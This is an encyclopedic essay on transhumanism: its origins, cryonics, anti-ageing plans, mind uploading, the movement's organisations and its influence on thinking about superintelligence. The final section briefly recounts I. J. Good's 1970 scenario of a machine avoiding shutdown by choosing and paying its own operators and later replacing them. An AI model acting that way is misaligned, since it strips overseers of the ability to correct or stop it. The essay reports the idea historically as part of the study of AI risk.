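# Transhumanism: its ideas, its organisations and its influence on thinking about AI

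## What transhumanists want, and where the idea came from

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present biological limits of human life, health and intelligence. Its adherents hope to overcome ageing and involuntary suffering. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in the 1950s, and the organised movement began in California in the late 1980s with the philosopher Max More and a group who called themselves Extropians. The Oxford English Dictionary added the word in 2008. *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008), a notice from the transhumanist think tank IEET, gives the dictionary's definition as a belief that the human race "can evolve beyond its current limitations", especially through science and technology.

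That definition includes a claim about what can be done but none about what should be. The historian Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, includes both. She writes that transhumanists affirm the possibility and the desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone may think it would be wonderful to live for five hundred years but that nobody ever will. Someone else may expect gene editing and brain implants to work very well, and want governments to ban them for that reason. The moral claim can be the weaker one that adults may enhance themselves if they wish, or the stronger one that the world would be better if many of them did.

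In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, argues that transhumanism does not depend on any of the spectacular technologies being feasible. Embryo screening, drugs for memory and mood, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine already existed or seemed a few decades off, and the moral question arises for each of them. He adds that the radical possibilities would deserve serious attention even if they were unlikely, because their effects would be so extreme, though this argument gives no reason to think them more likely.

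A posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. A transhuman, in Bostrom's usage, is a moderately enhanced person, somewhere between a present human and a posthuman, whereas a transhumanist is anyone who accepts transhumanism, enhanced or not. Transhumanists disagree about what a posthuman would be made of. The reference site Critical Posthumanism describes some who look forward to merging with computers and others who expect people to remain biological and rewrite their genes. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, treats the computational wing as central and reads the core idea as the claim that a mind is fundamentally information, so something other than a brain could run it. That reading fits mind uploading well, but it poorly describes a person who wants a longer healthy life in the body they already have.

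### From Condorcet to Bernal

Stories about escaping death are as old as writing, and most of the old ones end in punishment or loss. In the eighteenth century, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie described man as a machine. As Bostrom puts it, if human beings consist of ordinary matter under ordinary physical laws, people should in principle be able to alter human nature as they alter other things. The Marquis de Condorcet thought that medicine might leave only accidents and a slow wearing-out as causes of death, and that the average time before the wearing-out had no fixed upper limit, though he did not think people would become immortal. The modern argument about life extension is still roughly the same.

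Transhumanism's cosmic ambitions date from the nineteenth century. Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872) combined immortality, new bodies and the settlement of space. His Russian contemporary Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian, went further. He held that humanity had a "common task", the physical resurrection of all its dead ancestors by scientific means, and that people would have to settle other planets to make room for them. He inspired the movement known as Russian Cosmism, and Critical Posthumanism notes that some scholars call him the first transhumanist. Unlike most of his successors, he saw the work as a debt owed to the dead and a Christian duty, and gave little place to individual choice.

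In Britain, working scientists took up the idea. In *Daedalus* (1923), the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and cleverer, and that gestation in artificial wombs would become common. He also expected disgust, arguing that people see each new physical invention as blasphemy and each biological one as a perversion until they get used to it. J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) added space colonies, bionic implants and brains kept alive without bodies. Together the two books contain most of the modern transhumanist programme, though the word "transhumanism" appears in neither.

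### Huxley's word

Huxley was using the word "transhumanism" by 1951. Dunér found a private note dated 11 February of that year in which Huxley, who had come across "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, asks himself, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used the word publicly in lectures in Washington that April, and the journal *Psychiatry* printed them the same year. Bostrom's history and Farman's entry both date the word too late, to 1957, when Huxley published the essay "Transhumanism" in his collection *New Bottles for New Wine*. Some sources mistakenly give 1927, the year of the first edition of Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation*, which he revised and reissued in 1957.

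Huxley was not the first to use the word. In 1940 the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall wrote of transhumanism in St Paul, meaning a person's capacity to rise above the human condition towards God. Dard and Moatti (2016) report in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'* that the French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in a lecture at Pontigny on 28 May 1939, though Dunér puts his first use in 1937. Coutrot used the word loosely, to mean an ideology that would unite different human types, an umbrella over rival humanisms, or a humanism that evolves as people transform themselves. Dard and Moatti think this last sense is close to Huxley's, but Dunér denies that Coutrot had biological evolution in mind.

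Huxley may have borrowed the word from Coutrot through his brother, the novelist Aldous, who was Coutrot's friend. It could also have passed from Huxley to Coutrot, and Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle the point. The case that Huxley borrowed it from Lighthall is weaker, since Dunér found no record of meetings or letters between the two men. The only source Huxley himself recorded is Eliot.

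Huxley's essay *Transhumanism*, which runs to a few pages, may surprise readers who know only the present movement. As Farman observes, it leaves out the space travel and reproductive technology that Huxley and his colleagues liked to speculate about. Huxley writes that the universe is becoming conscious of itself through human beings, which makes humanity the "managing director" of evolution, a job it did not ask for and cannot refuse. The job is to realise human possibilities. Huxley thought most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity. His remedies were education, more attractive towns, a population policy and the teaching of spiritual experience, which he thought people could learn much as they learn tennis.

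Dunér's archival work explains the essay's tone by showing that Huxley wanted a successor to religion. He had earlier called his outlook "scientific humanism", which he came to find too materialistic, and then "evolutionary humanism", which he thought pointed too much to the past. Under all these names, he held that natural selection could produce no more large improvements, so any further advance would have to come from deliberate human control. He was also a prominent supporter of eugenics. Huxley does not quite settle in the essay how far this control should go. His formula is "man remaining man, but transcending himself", yet a few lines later he expects an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a population of *Homo erectus*. Later transhumanists have mostly kept the second idea and added machines as a means of achieving it.

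### Cryonics and the "transitional human"

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher who had begun to think about death while in hospital with a wound from the Second World War, gave the idea a practical application with cryonics. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962), he reasoned that chemical activity stops at very low temperatures and that medicine keeps improving, so a body frozen in liquid nitrogen could be kept until doctors were able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever caused the death. For this to work, the freezing must also preserve the structures that hold memory and character, and somebody must keep the body cold for as long as it takes.

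Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and ice crystals proved to do massive damage to cells. Cryonicists now replace much of the body's water with protective chemicals, and the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, founded in 1972, adopted vitrification, in which tissue solidifies like glass and forms few crystals. Nobody has revived a frozen human being, and the repair technology that revival requires, usually some form of molecular nanotechnology, remains hypothetical. Ettinger's book appeared in eleven languages and got him onto Johnny Carson's television show, but very few people volunteered. In Farman's account, those few had an outsized influence because cryonics brought biologists, space enthusiasts and computer scientists together in one small circle. In *Man into Superman* (1972), Ettinger used the word "transhuman" for what they hoped to become,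 without mentioning Julian Huxley.

The Iranian-born writer Fereidoun Esfandiary gave that word a different sense. He taught at the New School in New York in the 1960s and later renamed himself FM-2030, after the year in which he hoped to turn 100 and by which he expected people to be ageless. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he defined a transhuman as a "transitional human", someone whose technology, values and way of life form a link to posthumanity. His signs of the transition included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, in vitro fertilisation and the rejection of religion and traditional family values. Bostrom objects that nobody ever explained why things like plastic surgery and frequent flying bring a person closer to posthumanity. The criticism seems fair, and Bostrom's own definition, which is based on capacities, at least makes clear what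 one would have to measure.

Transhumanists disagree about whether Friedrich Nietzsche was also a forerunner of their movement. He taught that man is something to overcome, and his *Übermensch*, or overhuman, looks like an early posthuman. Bostrom considers the likeness superficial. He says Nietzsche had in mind the personal and cultural growth of exceptional individuals, whereas transhumanists care about everyone's welfare and owe more to John Stuart Mill. The German philosopher Stefan Sorgner replied in 2009, in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, that the kinship is real. He argued that Nietzsche and transhumanists both see humanity as one changeable stage in a changing nature and both value self-overcoming, and that nothing in Nietzsche rules out technology as a means to it. They disagree partly because Sorgner compares views of human nature while Bostrom compares politics,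 where his case is easier to make.

### Life extension: repairing the damage

For many transhumanists, tackling ageing comes first. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, written by someone who has been a transhumanist since the late 1980s, treats reversing ageing as the least that one should attempt and everything else as optional. The best-known plan is Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), proposed by Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist who turned to the theory of ageing.

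De Grey's starting point is that the body's normal chemistry causes damage all through life, and that the damage causes disease only once there is enough of it. Doctors usually step in at the end, when the disease has arrived. Many biologists of ageing would prefer to step in at the beginning and slow the chemistry down, which is hard because it is so intricate and because people need it. De Grey proposes to leave the chemistry alone and clear away the damage every so often, as a mechanic keeps a vintage car on the road. He sorts the damage into seven kinds, each with its own repair:

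- Stem cells would replace cells that the body has lost.
- Drugs or immune therapies would kill "senescent" cells, which have stopped dividing but refuse to die.
- Removing the genes that let cells divide without limit would block cancer.
- Back-up copies of mitochondrial genes, placed in the cell nucleus, would make mutations in the originals harmless.
- Imported enzymes would digest waste inside cells.
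- The immune system, suitably primed, would remove waste between cells.
- Other drugs would cut the chemical links that stiffen tissues such as artery walls.

The plan does not have to work perfectly. If the first treatments give a sixty-year-old another twenty years, better treatments may arrive in that time, and still better ones after that. De Grey calls the critical pace longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) dates the phrase to 2004. Someone who can expect 30 more years uses up one of them each calendar year, while medicine adds *g* years. After *t* years, the person has 30 − (1 − *g*)*t* years left.

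| Calendar years from now | Years left if medicine adds 0.3 a year | Years left if medicine adds 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 23 | 31 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 30 | 9 | 33 |
| 40 | 2 | 34 |

If *g* is 0.3, the balance reaches zero after about 43 years, so medical progress has added 13 years. If *g* is 1.1, it never reaches zero. The person is still not immortal, because these figures are averages, and accidents, violence and new infections still kill people. But there is no longer an age by which ageing would be expected to kill them. The argument depends on whether *g* can rise above 1 and stay there.

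It has never happened. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that women's life expectancy in the world's best-performing country had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, which makes *g* about 0.25. Even that overstates the gain for older people, because the figure counts from birth and much of the early gain came from saving infants. The same study also found that pessimists had repeatedly been wrong. Life expectancy passed the limits that experts published between 1928 and 1990 an average of five years after publication. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues said that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years without a breakthrough against ageing itself. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. De Grey can accept that result,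 since he never proposed to extrapolate the trend, but it means his case rests entirely on new kinds of treatment.

Many specialists have dismissed de Grey's ideas. In 2005 a group of 28 researchers wrote in *EMBO Reports* that the prospect of turning old people young within our lifetimes commanded no respect among informed scientists. Parts of his approach have since done better than that verdict suggests. Darren Baker and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported in 2016 that clearing senescent cells from middle age onwards lengthened the median life of genetically modified mice by about a quarter. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing gave mice two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, and lengthened their lives by about 30 per cent, more than either drug managed alone. That supports combining treatments. But these drugs reduce growth signals and so slow ageing, which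 is the strategy de Grey wanted to avoid. A single gain of 30 per cent in an animal that lives two or three years is also far from a gain that recurs every year. Money is less of an obstacle than it once was, and The New Yorker names Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman among the funders of anti-ageing research.

### Mind uploading: copying the brain

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, would let a mind exist without its biological body. In the procedure Bostrom describes, the first step is to scan a particular brain in sufficient detail, for instance by cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them with powerful microscopes, which destroys the brain. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer runs the resulting model. If this works, the mind continues as software,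 with its memories and personality, in a robot body or a virtual world.

Scanning and reconstruction have made progress. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

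The last step is harder to judge, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals alter it from moment to moment. Decades after the worm's wiring was mapped, researchers put a simulation of its nervous system into a Lego robot, and the science-fiction writer David Brin reported that it worked only "partly". Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fly in 2024, when they ran very crude model neurons on its wiring and correctly predicted which cells take part when it tastes sugar and feeds. In 2010 a writer in Scientific American thought the brain far too mysterious, and computers far too crude, for "cybernetic immortality" within a few decades. Computers have improved greatly since then, but understanding of the brain has advanced more slowly.

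Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagree about whether a person would survive a successful upload. One dispute is whether the software would be conscious, and another is whether it would be the same person, since a conscious copy might still be somebody else. Those who think the person would survive usually argue that a person is a pattern. The body replaces much of its matter over the years and nobody considers this death, so they conclude that survival must depend on continuity of memory and character, which an upload has. Opponents usually reply by imagining a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. The original gets up and meets the copy. They are now two people with separate experiences, and killing the original would plainly be killing someone. It is hard to see why the copy should become the original merely because the scanner destroys the brain.

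Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to resolve this problem, but accepting it means giving up the belief that identity is what matters in survival. Parfit argued that what matters is psychological continuity, which can hold between one person now and two people later. Once we know all the facts about that continuity, there may be no further fact about which of the two is "really" the original. Readers who accept this argument can regard uploading as about as good as ordinary survival, while those who don't should see it as a way of leaving behind a very good likeness. Life extension doesn't raise this problem, which is one reason to consider it separately from uploading.

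### How good are the dates?

Transhumanists have often put dates on their predictions. In 1995 seven contributors to the magazine *Extropy*, among them the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. According to TechCentral's *The vain dream of electronic immortality* (2016), the inventor Ray Kurzweil told a congress in 2013 that people would upload their entire minds "in just over 30 years". FM-2030, whose name included the year of his forecast, died in 2000 at 69, and Alcor froze his body.

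For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and plotted each predicted date against the year in which its author would turn seventy. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was in the audience, as writing that the years matched for every one of them. If so, the forecasters based their dates on their own ages rather than on the state of neuroscience.

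The evidence for this story is thin. It comes from Brooks' recollection ten years later, which does not include the number of predictions or the names. Kurzweil does not fit the pattern, since he would be in his mid-nineties by the date he predicted. The pattern also does not carry over well to related subjects such as human-level AI. AI Impacts, a research group, found that older people expected human-level AI only very slightly sooner than others, so any such effect is either very weak or hidden by something else. Perhaps the bias is strongest where the forecaster's own survival depends on the answer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

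The online essay *Futurism's Track Record* offers a milder verdict that is easier to defend, which is that past futurists judged fairly well what would become feasible but were often too optimistic about when. The essay explicitly presents this as an impression, not the result of a systematic survey. Errors about timing matter a great deal for life extension. If medicine adds 0.3 years to remaining life expectancy each year for a decade and 1.1 years annually after that, someone who began with 30 years left still has 23 when the rate changes, while someone who began with five has been dead for almost three years.

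## The organisations and their rival programmes

In the 1970s and 1980s, people interested in cryonics, life extension or space settlement mostly belonged to separate clubs. Bostrom writes that their shared views did not yet form a worldview. The organisations that later developed one agreed that people should be free to improve themselves but disagreed about the role of government. Max More's Extropians mostly wanted governments not to interfere, while the sociologist James Hughes wanted them to test enhancements and pay for them. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded an association open to both views. Pearce also had his own programme, the abolition of suffering.

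### The Extropians

More was born Max O'Connor and changed his name as a reminder to keep improving. According to The Observer (1995), he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor. He left Britain for a doctorate in Los Angeles, where he met Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. In 1988 they published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. Bell coined the word "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, though Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* traces an earlier use to a 1983 *Star Trek* novel. More used the word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

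The Extropy Institute followed in 1990 or 1992. The Institute's *Next Steps* (2006) gives the earlier year, while More's *New Mission Statement and Information* (1997) and Bostrom give the later one. Its founders may have started working under the name in 1990 and registered it two years later, but this is a guess. The Institute ran conferences and a mailing list on which several people who later wrote about AI risk first argued with one another. It was never large, and its third conference, in San Jose in 1997, drew 165 people.

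More first published his principles in 1990. By the mid-1990s, *The Extropian Principles* included self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and "spontaneous order", the idea that good social arrangements grow out of many voluntary decisions without a central plan. He applied this idea even to pollution, telling the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that the air should be privatised.

More then spent about two years trying to drop spontaneous order. In 1996 he planned to replace it with "self-ownership", but the Institute's 1997 list includes both. In October 1998 he told a correspondent that he was dropping "any talk of markets as fundamental", because even an economy without money would suit him if it worked and left people free to experiment. He replaced spontaneous order with "open society", which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) explains as free speech, the rule of law,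 decentralised power and opposition to authoritarian control.

More no longer tied extropianism to one economic system, so a supporter of public health care could now accept all seven principles, though the principles don't include it. He still preferred "exchange over compulsion" and distrusted coercive political solutions. His readers also changed little. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* notes that the Institute never adopted an official politics but attracted many libertarians.

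### The proactionary principle

The Institute made its most lasting contribution to policy near its end, at the "Vital Progress Summit" it held in 2004 in response to conservative opposition to new biotechnology. Participants spent much of the summit criticising the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain. The principle has no agreed wording, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two influential versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The scientists and activists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, calling for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

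More made six complaints about this in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). The most important is that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst that a technology could do and assume that forbidding it does no harm. His alternative requires them to count both. A first draft had seven steps, and More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, expanded them to ten:

1. Protect the freedom to innovate, and make those who want a restriction prove their case.
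2. Forecast by explicit, scientific methods, with disinterested experts and a devil's advocate.
3. Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose without the technology.
4. Consider the interests of everyone the decision could affect, and let them contribute.
5. Keep the method as simple as the problem allows.
6. Rank the harms. People come before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, known threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
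7. Consider a restriction only if the harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and keep it in proportion.
8. Let people make their own trade-offs wherever that is feasible.
9. Judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones.
10. Fix in advance what will cause the decision to be reopened.

Rapamycin is one of the two drugs in the 2025 mouse experiment. Doctors already give it to transplant patients because it suppresses the immune system, and some healthy people take small doses in the hope of ageing more slowly. Nobody knows whether it lengthens human life. A regulator might have to decide whether to license it for healthy people over sixty.

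A regulator who follows Wingspread can refuse the drug a licence because it may cause infections, and leave the manufacturer to prove it safe. That proof might take decades, because some harms might take that long to appear. The Rio wording concerns the environment, but a regulator who borrowed it could settle for a dose limit and a register of side effects. Under More's rule, whoever wants to refuse the licence has to justify the refusal and count the people who would age and die waiting for the drug.

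Suppose, using invented figures, that the drug has a 20 per cent chance of adding two healthy years to a user's life, and an 80 per cent chance of doing nothing for ageing while causing infections that take away three months. The expected gain is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A regulator who looks only at the harm would count only the expected loss of 0.2 years. More's regulator would probably issue the licence, require blood tests and set a date for a review. Actual drug regulation mixes the two approaches, since agencies weigh benefits against risks but put the burden of proof on both on the manufacturer.

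The principle protects the freedom to take a life-extension drug but is not a recommendation to take one. In a 2024 essay on these drugs, Max More worried that he would take one for decades "without ever knowing that I was experiencing the benefits", while risking harm.

The main objection to the proactionary principle is that it favours action even when the results cannot be reversed. A patient can stop taking rapamycin, for example, but nobody can recall an engineered organism once it has spread. Max More saw this difficulty, which is why step 6 gives priority to irreversible effects. But the same step puts immediate threats before distant ones and known threats before hypothetical ones, and step 7 rules out restrictions unless the harm is reasonably probable. The irreversible harms of a new technology are usually distant and hypothetical, and nobody can say how probable they are, so these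 other criteria give them less weight.

A proactionary can reply that delay is also irreversible for people who die in the meantime. This is a good answer for a life-saving drug, but a much weaker one when a mistake could kill a large part of the population, because More's case for experiment depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, suggest a different test. They grant that good decisions need not be cautious, since people sometimes have good reason to put gains before safety, as heroes do. But they think precaution is obligatory when there is a grave risk to people who have not consented to it. They borrow a comparison with Russian roulette, which a person may perhaps play with their own head but never with someone else's, however small the chance of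 a shot. This test would allow a sixty-year-old to take rapamycin but require the maker of the organism to wait. Most of what transhumanists want for themselves would pass. Genetic changes to embryos are harder to classify, because the future child cannot consent to having them or to going without them.

In May 2006 the board of the Extropy Institute voted unanimously to close it. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and the Institute's president, announced the decision to members in *Extropy Institute's Future* (2006). She wrote that the Institute's mission was "essentially completed" and that the proactionary principle was now the idea most worth promoting. By then most of the movement's organising happened elsewhere.

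### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 for transhumanists of every political persuasion. They also hoped to make the subject academically respectable, since critics had found some earlier gatherings cultish. They started a scholarly online journal. The association was very loosely organised until 2001, when Bostrom met Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker. Hughes became secretary, and the WTA soon adopted a constitution and gained legal status as a non-profit. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries and was run entirely by volunteers.

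Its two founding documents were a declaration and a list of frequently asked questions. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) had 22 named authors, including More, Pearce and Bostrom. Others revised it, and the board adopted the present text of eight clauses in March 2009. Those who endorse it hope to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". They also accept that technology could destroy most or all of what people value. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. Clause 5 therefore lists reducing them first among the urgent priorities that need heavy funding, ahead of extending life.

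Clause 7, the most radical, commits supporters to "the well-being of all sentience", including animals, modified life forms and any future artificial intellects. This is hard to reconcile with More's principle, since step 6 puts people and other intelligent beings ahead of other species. One can care about a mouse's welfare and still rank it below a person's, but the Declaration contains no such ranking.

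Clause 8 of the Declaration favours wide personal choice about enhancement, cryonics and reproduction. The Declaration does not settle who should pay for any of these, or whether a government agency should test them first. Libertarians and socialists can therefore both sign it, as the founders wanted, but it cannot resolve their disagreements on these questions.

The FAQ is longer and goes further. Bostrom wrote the first version with contributions from several others, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. The third version is online as Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*. It is an attempt at consensus and binds nobody. It treats competent adults as usually the best judges of their own good and rejects the view that moral status depends on species. For a society that finds its inequalities unacceptable, the FAQ favours taxing the rich and letting social security cover genetic enhancements,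 rather than banning them. It would also discourage enhancements that help one person only at another's expense, such as added height, which would give nobody an advantage if everybody grew ten centimetres.

The FAQ also gives two instructions that can conflict. The first is that at least some research should go as fast as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day and, by the FAQ's calculation, delaying life extension by a week means a million more deaths. The second is a rule of thumb to minimise the risk of an existential disaster before people can become posthuman. The FAQ says it would be unduly optimistic to put that risk below 20 per cent, but it offers no calculation for the figure and admits that any such estimate is partly subjective.

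Their proposed solution is "differential technological development", in which governments and researchers speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that vaccines, for instance, arrive before engineered pathogens. This works as long as the two kinds of technology are separate. When a single technology could both lengthen lives and cause extinction, a transhumanist has to decide which instruction takes priority, and the FAQ gives no way to weigh one against the other.

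The closure of the Extropy Institute left the WTA as the movement's main international body, and the WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Humanity+ says it now organises conferences, publishes *H+ Magazine*, issues press statements and coordinates student chapters and local groups.

### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

While More and Bostrom mainly want people to have greater capacities, Pearce, a utilitarian, wants people and animals to feel better. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he first put online in 1995, he argues that improving the world around people will never be enough to end suffering. Evolution shaped their moods to spread genes rather than to make them happy, and most people drift back to their usual level of contentment after good news or bad. People would have to change the biology that produces suffering, at first with better drugs and later perhaps with genetic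 engineering.

Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss" rather than uniform ecstasy, because people who felt equally good whatever happened would have no reason to do anything. If a person's moods now range from −10 to +10, after the redesign they might range from +20 to +40, so that even the worst day would be better than the best day is now. A quarrel with a friend would take the person from 38 to 24, which would still be unpleasant by comparison and worth putting right.

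A common objection is that pain protects the body. Children born unable to feel it bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. Pearce replies that pain protects people by giving them information, which they could get without hurting. A robot can pull its arm away from a flame without feeling anything, and a dip in well-being could give a person the same warning. He also points to naturally cheerful people who lead busy, responsible lives.

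The evidence supports Pearce better on mood than on pain. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, with a rare mutation that left her almost free of pain and anxiety. She had a career and a family and was in good spirits, which suggests that people can do without much of the misery they feel. But she often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning. Nothing in her body had replaced pain as a warning of injury, so the replacement Pearce proposes would still have to be invented.

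Pearce's programme also includes wild animals, which is hard to reconcile with the transhumanist emphasis on choice. A zebra cannot accept or refuse a redesign of its nervous system the way an adult can accept or refuse a drug that raises their mood. Pearce can answer that the zebra did not agree to be eaten either. This will convince people who put well-being first, but not those who are transhumanists mainly because they value individual freedom.

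### Hughes and democratic transhumanism

Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought the division between left and right could not describe these disputes. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he added a third axis, biopolitics, to the economic and cultural axes that political scientists commonly use. The economic axis runs from free markets to redistribution, and the cultural axis from conservative to liberal. The biopolitical axis runs from transhumanism to bioconservatism, which opposes using technology to extend human capacities or alter human nature.

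| Group | Economic politics | Cultural politics | Biopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Extropians | Free market | Liberal | Transhumanist |
| Democratic transhumanists | Redistribution | Liberal | Transhumanist |
| Religious right | Free market | Conservative | Bioconservative |
| Left-wing critics of biotechnology | Redistribution | Liberal | Bioconservative |

The scheme explains some odd alliances, such as the campaign against cloning by left-wing critics of biotechnology and religious conservatives, who agreed on little else. Hughes' position is in the second row, and he hoped to persuade people in the fourth that their economic views gave them no reason to oppose enhancement.

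Hughes' argument for safety regulation was partly practical. People will not accept powerful biological technologies they do not trust, and a few disasters in an unregulated market could lead to the bans that libertarians fear most. He made a similar argument for universal access. If only the rich can buy longer lives and better memories, they will pass the advantage to their children, and everyone else will have good reason to vote against the technology. He therefore wanted public health systems to provide enhancements once they were safe. Max More could answer that regulators have their own bias, because the public blames them for approving a drug that kills people but rarely for delaying one by ten years. Hughes' programme needs an agency that resists this pressure, and he was more confident than the Extropians that democracies could build one.

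In the third part of the case, Hughes argued that rights belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings with desires and plans, whether or not they are human. Great apes might qualify in part, and so might a sufficiently advanced machine. An enhanced person would keep all their rights. This view is narrower than the Declaration's concern for all sentience, since a mouse can suffer without being a person. An old difficulty is that newborn babies do not yet make plans, so anyone who bases rights on personhood has to protect babies on some other ground, such as what they will become or what other people owe them.

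Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) as a think tank in 2004. Under Hughes it became the base of the movement's left wing, whose members call themselves technoprogressives. The IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* includes a joint statement in favour of transnational cooperation against natural and man-made threats, whose signatories include French, German and Spanish transhumanist groups. The IEET still operates and publishes, under a new name, the journal that the WTA began.

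### Smaller branches

Other groups took the same aim into elections, churches and private projects. Zoltan Istvan, an American writer, founded the US Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for president in 2016, touring the country in a bus shaped like a coffin. He later sought office as a Libertarian and as a Republican, and the party continued under Gennady Stolyarov. According to More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Christian transhumanists are very rare and Mormon ones more numerous, perhaps because Mormons believe that humans can become more godlike. Both groups have active associations, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration* relates clause 7 of the declaration to Joseph Smith's teaching that animals have spirits. Terasem, which the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt founded with her wife Bina, still collects people's digital records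 in the hope that software will one day bring those people back. Members of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, which began in 2003, helped to set up the cryonics company KrioRus, and in 2021 two of its leaders fought over who should keep the frozen bodies. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, launched the 2045 Initiative in 2011, promising robot bodies controlled by human brains by 2020 and holographic bodies by 2045. The initiative organised the 2013 congress at which Kurzweil predicted uploading. It missed its first deadline and has done little in public since the mid-2010s.

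## How transhumanism shaped thinking about superintelligence and AI risk

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In the 1990s, transhumanists were among the few people who discussed the idea regularly, though neither the idea nor the fear of it began with them. Some of them later founded the institutes and forums where AI risk became a subject of research.

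### The intelligence explosion and its dates

The standard argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He expected somebody to build one before 2000, probably with "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was wrong about the date, but today's leading AI systems are huge artificial neural networks.

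Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor. If each generation halves the time, the next ones take a year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes four years. If improvements instead get harder to find by enough to cancel out the designer's greater ability, every generation takes two years and there is no intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the likely speed in 2008, and Hanson expected slower improvement.

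Fear of such machines is also older than organised transhumanism. Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) records that in 1951 Turing expected machines to take control. In 1970 Good explained that people might be unable to switch such a machine off because it could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued for building intelligent machines, which he described as humanity's descendants, while admitting that they threatened human existence. He reasoned that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that only a large and competent culture would survive it. He expected the "postbiological" world to differ from ours as much as ours differs from lifeless chemistry. His argument is about the survival of a culture, so it offers little to someone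 who wants people to survive too.

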